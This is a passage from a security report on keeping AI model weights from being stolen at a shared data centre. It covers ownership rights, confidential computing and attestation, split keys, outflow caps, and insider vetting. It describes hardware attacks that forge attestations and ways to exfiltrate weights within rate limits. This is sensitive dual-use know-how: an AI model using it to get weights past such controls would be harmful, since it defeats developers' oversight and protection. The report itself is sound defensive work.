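Compulsion by the host government is the hardest problem, because it makes separate defences fail together. The government can compel all eight parties at the example site. The guarding firm, the operator and the cloud provider might count as three layers of protection against a criminal, but they could count as only one against the government, since a single order could reach all three. RAND's warning about countries whose intelligence services would act against local companies applies fully here.

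A developer can still ask each party to promise to report any government demand to it where the law allows, to challenge demands that look unlawful, and to let it delete its weights at any time. These terms help when a government openly follows its own laws, but the developer has to rely on protections outside the host's reach if the government acts in secret. It can hold the encryption keys in another country, though the chips must still be able to use the weights while running the model. It can also choose never to send its most valuable models to the host country.

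War adds a risk that no agreement with the host can remove. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE in 2026, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened the Stargate campus, according to Just Security. After a strike, salvage crews may remove drives that nobody has listed. A developer with weights in a data centre at risk of attack needs to know beforehand which drives hold them and how to make the weights unreadable remotely.

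### What to allow the state fund

At the example site, the state fund owns 35% of the joint venture. It can vote its shares, veto new loans, inspect the site every quarter and make escorted visits. As only a tenant, the developer cannot rewrite the shareholders' agreement, but before it signs the lease it can make changes to that agreement a condition of moving in. The developer should ask whether the fund needs each right to protect its money, and whether that right could help someone reach the weights.

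| Right | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends and audited accounts | Allow | They give no route to the machines |
| Yearly totals for rent, power and time out of service | Allow | Detailed hourly figures could show when training runs start and stop |
| Veto over a sale of the whole site | Allow | It protects the investment |
| Veto over new loans | Allow, except for loans that pay for security | The fund could otherwise block an upgrade |
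| Quarterly inspection | Replace with an independent assessor's report | The fund needs to know that the site is sound, not how its defences work |
| Escorted visits | Allow outside the server halls and control rooms | Visitors can see, photograph or leave things |
| Board or observer seat | Allow for finance; exclude from security discussions | Board papers may describe weaknesses |
| Network plans, camera positions and staff lists | Refuse | They would help a thief plan |
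| Placing its own employees at the site | Refuse | It would turn an owner into an insider |
| Vote on the operator | Pass to an independent person | It is the fund's main route to the weights |
| First refusal on the other members' shares | Refuse | It could lead to a majority |

Removing the state fund's vote on the operator would let the infrastructure fund decide alone. Without the state fund's 35%, the infrastructure fund's 40% stake would carry about 62% of the votes (40 ÷ 65), enough to appoint any operator it liked without the builder's agreement. If the infrastructure fund's own investors included foreign states, the developer might have made things worse.

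An arrangement modelled on the proxy agreement avoids this. The state fund keeps its shares and profits, but an independent person votes its 35% whenever the venture chooses or dismisses the operator. Decisions still require any two of the three votes. The fund must not be able to dismiss that person for voting against its wishes, and the developer should be able to veto the person's appointment. The fund will probably want something in return, such as a larger share of the rent.

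If the example site were in the United States, the parties would also have to consider CFIUS. A fund wholly owned by a foreign state would be well above the 25% threshold, so if the venture counted as a sensitive business, the fund would have to notify CFIUS before buying its stake. The loan veto might complicate this because, although it gives no access to the weights, borrowing is one of the important matters CFIUS considers when deciding whether an investor has control.

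A sale can undo all of this, so the agreement should require notice to the developer before any member's shares change hands. The developer should then check:

1. Who will hold each share afterwards, including the investors behind any fund. If the state fund had also put money into the infrastructure fund, the same state would have an interest in members holding 75% of the venture.
2. Whether any buyer would pass 50%. The state fund would do so if it bought out the builder, so the independent person should vote every share the fund owns, including shares it buys later.
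3. Which rights appear only after a sale or a missed payment, such as a lender's right to replace the operator.
4. Whether the new owner plans to merge the site's computer systems with its own, since T-Mobile's failures began with a merger of that kind.
5. Which governments can compel the new owner.

The developer should block any merger of systems that affects the door controls or the management network until it has agreed to the plan. About three months after the sale, it should compare the badges and accounts in use with the pre-sale list, because new managers often bring in their own contractors.

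## Keeping the weights unreadable to those who run the machines

Contracts with investors, operators and host governments restrict who may approach the weights, and encryption can make a copy useless to anyone who gets to them anyway. Ordinary encryption is enough for weights in storage or crossing a network, but a chip has to calculate with the actual numbers, so at some point it needs them in readable form, or plaintext. Techniques for calculating on data without decrypting it are not yet practical at the scale of AI models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

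Confidential computing is the practical alternative. A processor with this feature sets aside a protected environment whose memory the server's own operating system cannot read, and turns off the debugging tools an administrator could use to look inside. It can also produce an attestation, a signed proof of what chip it is and which software it is running. A developer can check this proof remotely before sending the machine any secrets.

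### How the weights get in

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design works roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights on its own systems and sends the encrypted file to storage at the site. It then encrypts the key to that file with a second key, which never leaves the developer's key service.
2. The cloud provider starts a protected environment on a server and loads a program that can run the model. The program contains no secrets, so every party can inspect it.
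3. The hardware signs an attestation. This includes a fingerprint of the program, a short number that would change if anyone altered a single byte, and a temporary public key made inside the protected environment.
4. The developer's key service checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the fingerprint matches a program the developer has approved.
5. If both checks succeed, the key service decrypts the key to the weights, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it. The message crosses the cloud provider's network, but only the protected environment can open it.
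6. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected environment and passes them to the AI chips over an encrypted link.

Nvidia recommends much the same sequence for developers whose models run on a customer's premises. To provide this protection, its chips need an Intel or AMD processor with its own confidential computing feature, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025). The key service therefore has to check two proofs, one for the processor and one for the AI chip.

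A matching fingerprint proves that the server is running the approved program, but not that the program is safe. Whoever compiled it could have added a way to leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that each party build the program from the same source code and check that the results are identical. The developer also has to remove old versions from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker could start a version with a known flaw, and it would pass the check.

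Confidential computing used to have a reputation for being slow. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, put the delay at 10–20% and gave it as a reason why most models still answer requests without this protection. Newer measurements are lower. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models with the protection on and off on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips:

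| Work | Output lost to the protection |
|---|---|
| Answering requests, well-configured software | About 1–3% |
| Answering requests, poorly suited software or settings | 30–40% |
| Training | 10–13% |

Training slows down more because the chips exchange more data with one another and have to encrypt it. A 90-day training run would take about ten days longer. The two researchers work for the company Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed and assumed the security worked. They also tested only one server, while the example site's model needs at least eleven chips. Nvidia advertises in *Confidential AI Solutions* that its newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends the protection to a whole rack with little loss of speed.

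### What the cloud provider and operator can still do

The cloud provider still runs the server. It can stop, duplicate or reconfigure the virtual machines on it, or refuse to run them. It can see when data enters and leaves and how much, and the hall's operator can see how much power the hall draws. The provider can read customers' questions if the encryption ends at its own front-end servers, but not if the encryption ends only inside the protected environment.

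The provider can also copy the encrypted weights and keep them in case the key leaks later. Changing the key does not protect copies already made. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore count the theft of encrypted weights as a real risk, even though the thief cannot use them yet. The developer should limit access to the encrypted file too, and treat its theft as an incident.

The weights are also probably unencrypted in the AI chip's memory. Asad and Grunseid say they are always encrypted, including in that memory, but the parts of the system they list as encrypted are all connections, either between processor and chip or between chips. Jain and colleagues write that the chip controls who may read its memory but does not encrypt the contents. Their account is more specific, and if it is right, someone who got past the access controls could read the weights.

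Outsiders have trouble checking such details. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs how Nvidia's system works from scattered documents and experiments, because only one component was open source. For some of the others, it offers only informed guesses. A developer that rents these chips therefore trusts the manufacturer as well as the companies at the site.

### Who holds the key

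The protection is only as good as the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run it:

| Location of the key service | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Convenient; may check attestations already | The provider could bypass the rules, and so could a thief with the developer's administrator account |
| A machine the developer controls elsewhere | Out of the cloud provider's reach | The developer has to build it well and secure the connection to the site |
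| Inside the protected environment | The key never leaves it | Hard to build, and dependent on the hardware at the site |

The first option is a poor choice when the cloud provider itself might try to steal the weights, since it would hold both the encrypted weights and the means to decrypt them. RAND's SL4 and SL5 requirements effectively call for the third. A developer worried about the host government may still prefer the second, because the developer can stop releasing keys even from outside the country, whereas a key inside the building stays there if the government cuts the connection. For especially risky models, the developer can keep the key service disconnected until a server needs the key. The developer should log every release in any case.

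One dishonest administrator at the developer could still misuse the key service. *Split keys* take away that power. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the developer hides a key, K, in a curve:

y = K + ax + bx²

It picks *a* and *b* at random and gives each of five holders one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and therefore K. Two points reveal nothing, because for every possible K there is a curve that passes through them. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic with whole numbers that wrap around, but the principle is the same.)

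Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each holder in a given year, and the five chances are independent. The chance of getting at least three shares is the sum of the chances of getting exactly three, four or five:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.12%

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four holders out of five. With a single holder the chance would be 5%, so splitting the key cuts the risk by a factor of about 43.

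Most of that benefit disappears if the holders share an owner or a supplier. If one company owns three of them and can order them to hand over their shares, an attacker needs to compromise only that company, and the chance goes back up to 5%. If instead all five holders store their shares in the same software, and there is a 1% chance that someone breaks it, the total chance is about 1.1%. The access map already lists owners and shared suppliers, so the developer can use it to choose holders.

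The choice is awkward, though. If outside companies hold three of the five shares, they can release the key without the developer. If the developer's own staff hold three, one break-in at the developer may be enough. A rule that counts the two groups separately avoids both problems. Suppose three employees and two outside firms each hold a share, and a release needs two employees and one firm. Even if a single break-in compromised all three employees, the attacker would still need one of the firms. The chance of both would be:

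0.05 × (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5%

The holders should not have to approve every routine restart. Hardware at large sites fails daily, and people woken every night to approve requests will soon approve them without checking. The key service can release keys automatically to approved machines running approved software, and require the holders' consent to change which machines or software are approved, or to export a key. A thief would want to make those changes because a simple edit to the rules can be enough to decrypt the weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend split keys in the SL5 draft, as one way to enforce dual authorization, which requires two people to approve a sensitive action.

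Split keys don't protect unencrypted weights. An attacker doesn't need a key if they can read the plaintext in a running chip, or if they find the copy that the developer made before encrypting the model or an old checkpoint in a backup. The developer should destroy unencrypted copies once the encrypted one works, or keep them somewhere at least as secure.

### Weight enclaves and limits on outflow

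Encryption and attestation are meant to stop anyone from getting the plaintext weights. In case they fail, the SL5 draft also limits how fast data can leave. It puts every system that reads the weights directly into a weight enclave, an isolated part of the network within a single building. Only software that the developer has tested and signed may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Researchers work outside the enclave on a wider network, which itself has no internet connection.

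Hardware at the edge of the enclave caps the rate at which data can flow out. Because the cap is physical, an intruder who controls all the software inside still cannot exceed it. The time needed to send out a model is its size divided by the rate:

time = size ÷ rate

The example site's 2 terabytes are 16 trillion bits, so:

| Outflow rate | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | About 185 days |
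| 32 megabits per second | About 5.8 days |
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds |

Brown, Rivera and colleagues found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that compression shortens these times, in some cases from months to days. Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to set its own cap according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

A cap of 1 megabit per second sounds safe, but it is too low for a busy commercial service. Suppose the example site produces a million tokens a second for its customers, at about four bytes each:

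1,000,000 × 4 bytes × 8 bits = 32 megabits per second

The slow cap would let through only about 3% of those answers. Raising it to 32 megabits per second would let them all through, but a thief who could use the whole connection could then steal the weights in less than six days. According to the draft, a cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and other controls are necessary where it isn't.

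The developer can reduce the output instead. Many models write long passages of reasoning before they answer, and the enclave can discard the reasoning and send out only the answer. If three-quarters of the million tokens were reasoning, the site would need only 8 megabits per second, and the theft would take about 23 days. The developer could also run a less capable model outside the enclave for customers and keep the most valuable one for internal work, where 1 megabit per second may be enough.

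A cap only delays the theft, so someone has to notice it before it is complete. The groups behind several of the supplier breaches stayed undetected for more than a year, longer than the 185 days that the slow cap allows. The draft therefore adds monitoring. One useful check compares the amount of data leaving with the number of tokens the service has produced. If the enclave sends 32 megabits per second while customers receive only half a million tokens per second, the enclave is sending out other data as well.

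The cap also has to apply to the combined traffic from all exits. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each can send 1 megabit per second, a thief who controls all ten can take a different tenth from each and finish in under 19 days. The management network and any remote support connection are exits too. At the example site, the cloud provider might install an expensive limiter on the main connection while the repair firm's support line still had no limit.

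A cap on transfers does not stop a person from carrying out a drive. The enclave may make this easier to disguise, because the draft says that transfers too large for the cap should travel on encrypted drives, so guards will be used to seeing drives leave. The site needs a list of every drive that may go in or out, and each drive's key should travel separately from the drive.

### If the site's owner is the suspect

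Makers of commercial chips designed confidential computing mainly to stop software attacks, and according to Thiergart and colleagues, their threat models exclude physical attacks. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend partly on the Intel or AMD processor beside them, so a weakness in that processor can undo the AI chip's protection.

Researchers demonstrated this in October 2025 with an attack called TEE.fail. They defeated the latest protections from Intel and AMD by adding a small, cheap device to a server. SecurityWeek reports that they could also break the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, because it depends on the processor's attestation. The attack takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), but the attacker also needs control of the server's operating system.

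Two more results appeared in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses added hardware to interfere with protected environments on Intel and AMD servers, and can forge an attestation on Intel's. The attack also requires control of the server (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). *Mior* (2026) describes a weakness in AMD's system that can be exploited without added hardware by whoever controls the software that runs the virtual machines. At a shared site, that is usually the cloud provider.

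Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025), its reply to the first of these attacks, that such physical attacks were out of scope. AMD took the same position, and neither company planned a fix, according to SC Media. A full solution would require changing how the processor encrypts its memory. Sakurai, in *TEE Anchor* (2026), considers waiting for this change unrealistic and suggests relying on well-guarded buildings in the meantime.

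That advice makes sense for a customer who trusts the data centre and fears outsiders, because an outsider would struggle to both control a server's software and open its case. But at the example site, the cloud provider already controls the software, an operator chosen by the owners decides who enters the hall, and the repair firm opens servers as part of its job. The developer would therefore depend on the people it had hoped it would not need to trust.

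A forged attestation is worse than a leak from one machine, because it can cause the key service to send the key to an attacker. Splitting the key among five holders would not help if all five approved its release based on the same forged attestation.

Even a genuine attestation does not show where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can divert a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one without the client noticing. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

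Sakurai proposes that the organisation managing the machines sign a certificate for each processor's unique number. The key service would then refuse any processor without one. In a prototype, the extra check took a few milliseconds. Intel has proposed a similar scheme for its own processors. At the example site, the developer could keep its own list of processor numbers, recorded as the servers were installed. This would make it much harder to pass off a machine in a distant laboratory as one in the hall. But Sakurai's proposal does not cover attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, such as a dishonest owner.

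Confidential computing is still worth having because it removes the easiest route to the weights for people who have remote access to a server but never go near it. Many administrators are in that position, as were the intruders in most of the supplier breaches, who used a stolen login. But the example site's target is SL4, and RAND's 2024 report strongly recommended confidential computing at that level on the condition that it also resists physical attack. Current commercial products do not meet that condition, so the developer should not count them as enough for SL4, even if their attestation checks pass. Until better hardware is available, the developer has to control who opens the servers, for instance by having its own staff watch every repair.

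### Designs for stronger protection

Experts broadly agree that the hardware needs work. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society to rank what would do most for AI security. The respondents ranked confidential computing for weights and other key components fourth and a tamper-proof module for holding weights eighth. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security services to AI companies, but RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

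Three current proposals tackle different parts of the problem:

| Proposal | How it protects the weights | Main drawback | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's secure inference data centre | A special building with separated systems, one-way links and very few visitors | Little connectivity or flexibility | A design, ready for detailed engineering |
| Secure weight module | Tamper-resistant hardware that holds the weights | Somebody has to develop it | A research priority |
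| Weight Custody Manifest | Releases the key only to machines that meet signed conditions | Depends on the security of existing chips | An early version for developers |

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal. The buildings would run finished models at SL5, behind data diodes, which are links that physically carry data in only one direction. Engineers would check the most important components with mathematical proofs. RAND believes such a site could be built today with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. It recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes.

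These sites would be less convenient to use because their software would be fixed, connections limited and physical access restricted. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides, Comer and Young (2026), a RAND researcher and a consultant, made similar choices for a site facing a state attacker, accepting a service that would be slow and sometimes unavailable. They also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre, as most shared sites would be doing, has limited benefit.

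A secure weight module would protect against someone who opens the server. Banks already keep encryption keys in small devices that erase the keys if anyone tampers with the casing. Weights are harder to protect this way because the example site's model is 2 terabytes, compared with 32 bytes for a key, and because the chips have to read the weights constantly while the model runs. The module would probably have to contain the AI chips or connect to them very closely. The SL5 draft calls for chipmakers to provide something similar, with tamper protection wherever weights exist in plaintext and, if necessary, automatic erasure.

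The Weight Custody Manifest is the easiest of the three to try. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released it in September 2026 as an open standard for the key-release sequence (Pogorelec, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, 2026). The developer signs a list of conditions. A key broker then sends each machine a single-use challenge, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation, and checks the reply against the conditions. The developer can withdraw access later, but a thief who has already extracted a key will still have it.

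The public demonstration runs on an ordinary computer, with a placeholder key and synthetic evidence in place of real attestations. Its 91 tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip, so they show that the rules work as written, but not that any particular server is secure. OPAQUE reports that it also ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two companies' clouds. Even on real hardware, the broker cannot tell a genuine signature from one that an attacker made with a key taken from a chip. Pogorelec notes that OPAQUE does not claim to have solved this.

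The developer at the example site could use the Weight Custody Manifest or something like it now, after testing it on the cloud provider's actual servers. The developer could also add an outflow cap and a weight enclave if it arranged them before construction finished. RAND's design would probably need a separate building with a single operator, and the module is not yet an option.

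## Managing insiders who work for different employers

Current hardware cannot protect the weights from somebody who opens a server, so the developer has to trust the people in the building. Companies usually look for dishonest staff through an insider threat programme, which combines information from the personnel department with computer and door-lock records. NIST's catalogue of security controls, which Thiergart and colleagues build on in the SL5 draft, treats personnel records as especially important because some insider crimes follow visible trouble at work, such as lasting resentment or quarrels with colleagues.

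Insider threat programmes are designed for a single employer that keeps the personnel file, runs the monitoring and can suspend someone within minutes. At a shared site, several companies divide these powers.

### How Google caught Linwei Ding

Even a company that holds all the records can be slow to connect them. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 and gave him access to confidential information about the chips and software in its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He copied their contents into the notes application on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He did not tell Google that a Chinese start-up had offered him the post of chief technology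 officer during the same period, or that he had founded another by the end of May 2023.

Google noticed when Ding uploaded more files in December 2023, this time from China. He told an investigator on December 8 that he wanted the files as evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google did not suspend his network access, lock his laptop or search his past activity until three weeks later, when it learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as a start-up's chief executive. The search revealed the earlier uploads. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China, including the day he spoke to the investigator. By the time Google suspended his access, he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

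In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On September 1, the judge sentenced him to one year minus a day in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

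Ding took designs, not weights, but the same method would work perfectly well for an encryption key.

About 19 months passed between the first upload and its discovery, although Google owned the badge records, the cameras, the network logs and the personnel file. At the example site, an investigator would have to collect the same evidence from several companies:

| Person | Who holds the personnel file and can dismiss them | Who records their movements | Who records their computer activity |
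|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | Guarding firm | Operator and guarding firm | Operator and guarding firm |
| Repair technician | Repair firm | Operator and guarding firm | Cloud provider |
| Cloud administrator | Cloud provider | Operator and guarding firm | Cloud provider |
| Researcher | Developer | Operator and guarding firm, during visits | Developer and cloud provider |

Suppose the repair firm is in a dispute with a technician over pay, the guards see him arrive twice without a work ticket, and the cloud provider detects attempts to connect from his laptop to servers he was not sent to fix. Together these facts would justify keeping him out, but each company knows only one of them. If the repair firm dismisses him and tells nobody, his badge will still open the door. The guards are a special case because they use the same badge and camera systems that record their own movements.

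### The SL5 draft's five levels

Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five sensitivity levels by how much access each job gives to the protected models and the systems around them. The company assigns each position a level and reviews it every year. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, but the company can check the answers only against sources open to private employers.

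| Level | Checks and monitoring | What the person agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Baseline checks at SenL-1; periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | More than the levels below | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and their references | Giving notice of travel; following dual authorization |
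| SenL-5 | The same interviews; intensive monitoring | Special rules for custodians of the weights; restrictions after leaving |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. It also rescreens people when they move to a more sensitive job or when monitoring raises a concern.

Screening at these intervals could easily have missed Ding, because his first series of uploads lasted less than a year and could have fallen entirely between two checks, even at the top level. A rule against second jobs would not have been new to him either. His contract with Google already barred work that conflicted with its business, and he did not tell Google about his other work.

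The draft adds rules that still help when vetting has failed. Two people must approve any sensitive operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. Two authorised people must be present at all times in the protected areas, called Red Zones. SenL-5 holders may enter these areas unescorted. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and outside vendors, needs a SenL-5 escort the whole time, and the company must log what they do.

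These rules require a lot of people. Keeping two SenL-5 holders in one hall around the clock takes 2 × 24 × 7 = 336 hours of work a week, or about ten people if each works 35 hours a week after leave and training. A site can reduce the number by locking the hall when nobody needs to be inside.

### One access list for several employers

At the example site, the developer should insist on a single access list covering all eight parties. The list would give each person's employer, sensitivity level, permitted rooms and accounts, and the date their access expires. The door system and the management network would admit nobody else. The sensitivity level should depend on what the person can reach, regardless of who employs them. A cloud administrator who can change the software on servers holding the weights needs SenL-5, while a repair technician can stay at a low level if they never enter a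 hall alone.

The employers also need a common vetting standard. Britain has a version of this for companies that do secret government work. The state vets the employees, and some companies can sponsor their own staff for vetting but must then manage the risks, according to the UK government's *IPSA Policy* (2021). Officials also assess each company's "aftercare", which includes monitoring, discipline, welfare and risk assessment, according to the UK government's *IPSA Accreditation Guide* (2021). In Canada, screening for government work covers leases and subcontracts as well as contracts, and must be complete before anyone gets access to protected work sites, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Chapter 4*. The example site could follow the British model by having one independent assessor check how each employer vets its people. The developer would then know, without reading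 the guards' files, that they had passed the agreed checks.

At a shared site, dual authorization should also require the two approvers to work for different companies. A manager can pressure two subordinates, and a custodian and a colleague from the same office could satisfy the draft's rule. The approval software should reject a second approval from the same company, or from one that the access map shows has the same owner or staffing agency. NIST also suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder.

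Removing people quickly matters as much as admitting them carefully. Suppose 600 people hold badges at the example site and 30% of them leave their jobs each year. If each badge stays active for an average of ten days after its holder leaves, the number of former employees with working badges at any moment is:

600 × 0.3 × 10 ÷ 365 ≈ 4.9, or about five people

Cutting the delay to half a day brings the average down to about 0.25. A clause requiring employers to report every departure the same day would help, but busy offices will sometimes forget. Making access lapse by default is safer. Each employer confirms its current staff every morning, and the door system and the management network block anyone not confirmed. Any party should also be able to suspend a person from the site immediately, but restoring access should require two companies to agree.

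The developer should treat suspending a worker from the site as separate from dismissing them. It can decide who goes near its weights, but it should leave pay, discipline and dismissal to the worker's employer. If it starts making those decisions for another company's staff, courts in some countries may treat it as their employer too.

### What employers may tell one another

Data protection law limits how the companies can share personnel files. In the European Union, a private company may process criminal records only where EU or national law authorises it. In 2022, Spain's data protection authority fined an Amazon delivery company €2 million for asking self-employed drivers to prove that they had no criminal record. A data centre in Spain that demanded the same proof from every visiting technician could face a similar problem, unless a specific law covered its work. Consent is a weak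 alternative because a worker who needs the job can hardly refuse.

US law varies more by state. Illinois, for example, requires a private company to get written consent before it collects someone's fingerprint, and generally before it passes the fingerprint to another company. Companies that share a door system with fingerprint readers would do both. Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring in Illinois and California among their open questions, along with how to screen people who are not US citizens or who work in offices abroad.

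The parties can still share warning signs if they share very little about each person:

1. Each employer tells its workers in writing what it may report, to whom and why.
2. It keeps the personnel file and sends the site's security manager only one of three signals: no concern, escort only, or suspend.
3. If two companies raise concerns about the same person, a small group with a lawyer and someone from that person's employer looks at the details.
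4. The person hears the concern and can answer it, unless that would ruin an investigation.
5. The group deletes the information after a fixed period.

Companies can do much of the useful checking without personnel files. Google's security system raised an alert if an employee's badge and login appeared in different places. At the example site, the operator and the cloud provider could run the same check using badge numbers and account numbers, and look up a name only when the locations conflict. Local lawyers should still approve the scheme, since a number that can be traced to a person usually counts as personal data in Europe.

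### Microsoft's digital escorts

Escorting helps only if the escort understands the work. In July 2025, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain US Defense Department cloud systems. Pentagon rules barred foreigners from handling the sensitive data in those systems, so Microsoft used "digital escorts", who were people in the US with security clearances. An engineer in China would describe a job, such as fixing a fault, and supply the commands, which the escort would paste into the Pentagon's system.

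Many of the escorts could not judge what they were pasting. Some were former soldiers who had little programming experience and earned barely more than the minimum wage. At one contractor, a team of about 50 handled hundreds of these exchanges a month. A former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system told ProPublica that escorts would not know if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. Microsoft replied that the engineers had no direct access to customers' data, that the escorts received training, and that it had an internal review process for requests.

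Three days after the report appeared, Microsoft said it had stopped using teams in China to support the Pentagon's cloud, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a two-week review. In August he sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern, required an outside audit at the company's expense and opened a separate investigation. He also told the department's other software suppliers to find and end any Chinese involvement in its systems. The Pentagon tightened its cloud rules in September, barring staff based in China and requiring technically qualified escorts and detailed records for other foreign workers. A law President Trump signed in December 2025 banned access from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

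No public evidence shows that any of the engineers in China misused the arrangement. Misuse would have been hard to detect, though, because the commands came from the accounts of trusted Americans. The escorts' clearances addressed the risk that an escort would betray the Pentagon, but the larger danger was that an honest escort would run a malicious command without recognising it. ProPublica also found that a security plan Microsoft gave the Pentagon described its use of escorts but did not mention that the engineers were in China. A developer should therefore ask its cloud provider where the escorted engineers are, as well as who escorts them.

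A guard in a server hall can see whether a technician pockets a drive, but would probably not recognise the small device that researchers used in the TEE.fail attack. The escort for a repair should therefore be a hardware engineer who knows what each step should look like and has the authority to stop the work. For remote repairs, a second engineer should read every script before anyone runs it. If nobody on the site's side understands a script, it should not run on a machine that can access the weights.

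### Replacing a failed server tray

Suppose a tray fails at the example site at 11 p.m. The tray is a removable unit with four AI chips, a processor and two storage drives. The model runs on eleven chips, so these four held roughly 36% of the weights while they were running. The drives may hold a complete encrypted copy.

The repair can wait until morning as long as spare trays can keep the model running. At Abilene's planned price of about $100,000 per chip, spread over five years, leaving four chips idle for 12 hours wastes about $110, which is too little to justify letting a technician in when no custodian is on duty.

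The repair then goes as follows:

| Step | Who does it | Who approves or checks |
|---|---|---|
| Open a ticket for one tray, identified by serial number | Cloud provider | A custodian from the developer and a manager from the cloud provider |
| Remove the tray from the list of machines that may receive the key | Developer | Cloud provider confirms |
| Shut the tray down and cut its network connections | Cloud provider | Developer's custodian |
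| Admit the technician, without a phone or laptop | Guard | The access list and the ticket must match |
| Take out the failed tray | Repair technician | Cloud provider's hardware engineer and developer's custodian, both present throughout |
| Remove the drives and seal them in a numbered bag | Cloud provider's engineer | Developer's custodian |
| Inspect and install the new tray | Repair technician | Cloud provider's engineer looks for added parts and checks serial numbers |
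| Test the tray and allow it to receive the key | Cloud provider and developer | The same two companies that approved the ticket |

The custodian, the hardware engineer and the technician are in the hall, and the guard stays at the door. The custodian and the engineer both hold SenL-5, so they satisfy the two-person rule and can escort the technician. They also work for different companies. If the technician needs a laptop, he uses a site-owned one that can connect only to the new tray.

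The technician leaves with only what he brought in. The drives stay in the building, where two people from different companies watch a machine shred them. The failed tray stays in a locked store until the cloud provider's engineer has checked it for other parts that keep data without power. The memory in the chips loses its contents soon after the power goes off. The tray can then go back to the manufacturer, and the guard compares its serial number with a release form that both companies have signed.

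A warranty may require the cloud provider to return the drives as well. The developer should ensure that the contract allows the drives to be destroyed instead, and should pay for them, since they cost almost nothing compared with the model. If several trays fail every day, grouping the repairs into one supervised session would reduce the number of visits and give the escorts time to watch the work carefully.

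### Private vetting or government clearance

In the US, no federal rule requires background checks or security clearances for people with access to AI data centres, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). The electricity sector does have rules for its staff. A developer cannot simply apply for government vetting, because a clearance requires a government agency as sponsor and a need to see classified information, as Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues explain in *The Personnel Vetting Process*. Guards and technicians at a commercial site normally have neither.

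The case for involving the government is that it can find out much more about staff than a private employer can. Its investigators interview people and search official databases. Automated checks then continue after staff are cleared, looking for signs of problems including terrorism, crime, unusual foreign travel and suspicious financial activity. A private employer can buy a credit report but cannot search intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited, and suggest that developers may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or a new law. Nevo includes personnel security in his proposed national programme.

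Supporters of private vetting argue that government clearances take too long. At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing (2024), a senator who had worked on reform for almost a decade said the old system made people wait far too long. The new automatic checks should help with people who already hold clearances, but a new technician still needs an investigation. RAND also warned that overly strict security requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms. A clearance also doesn't guarantee that someone will protect secrets, since clearance holders have leaked large numbers of US secrets.

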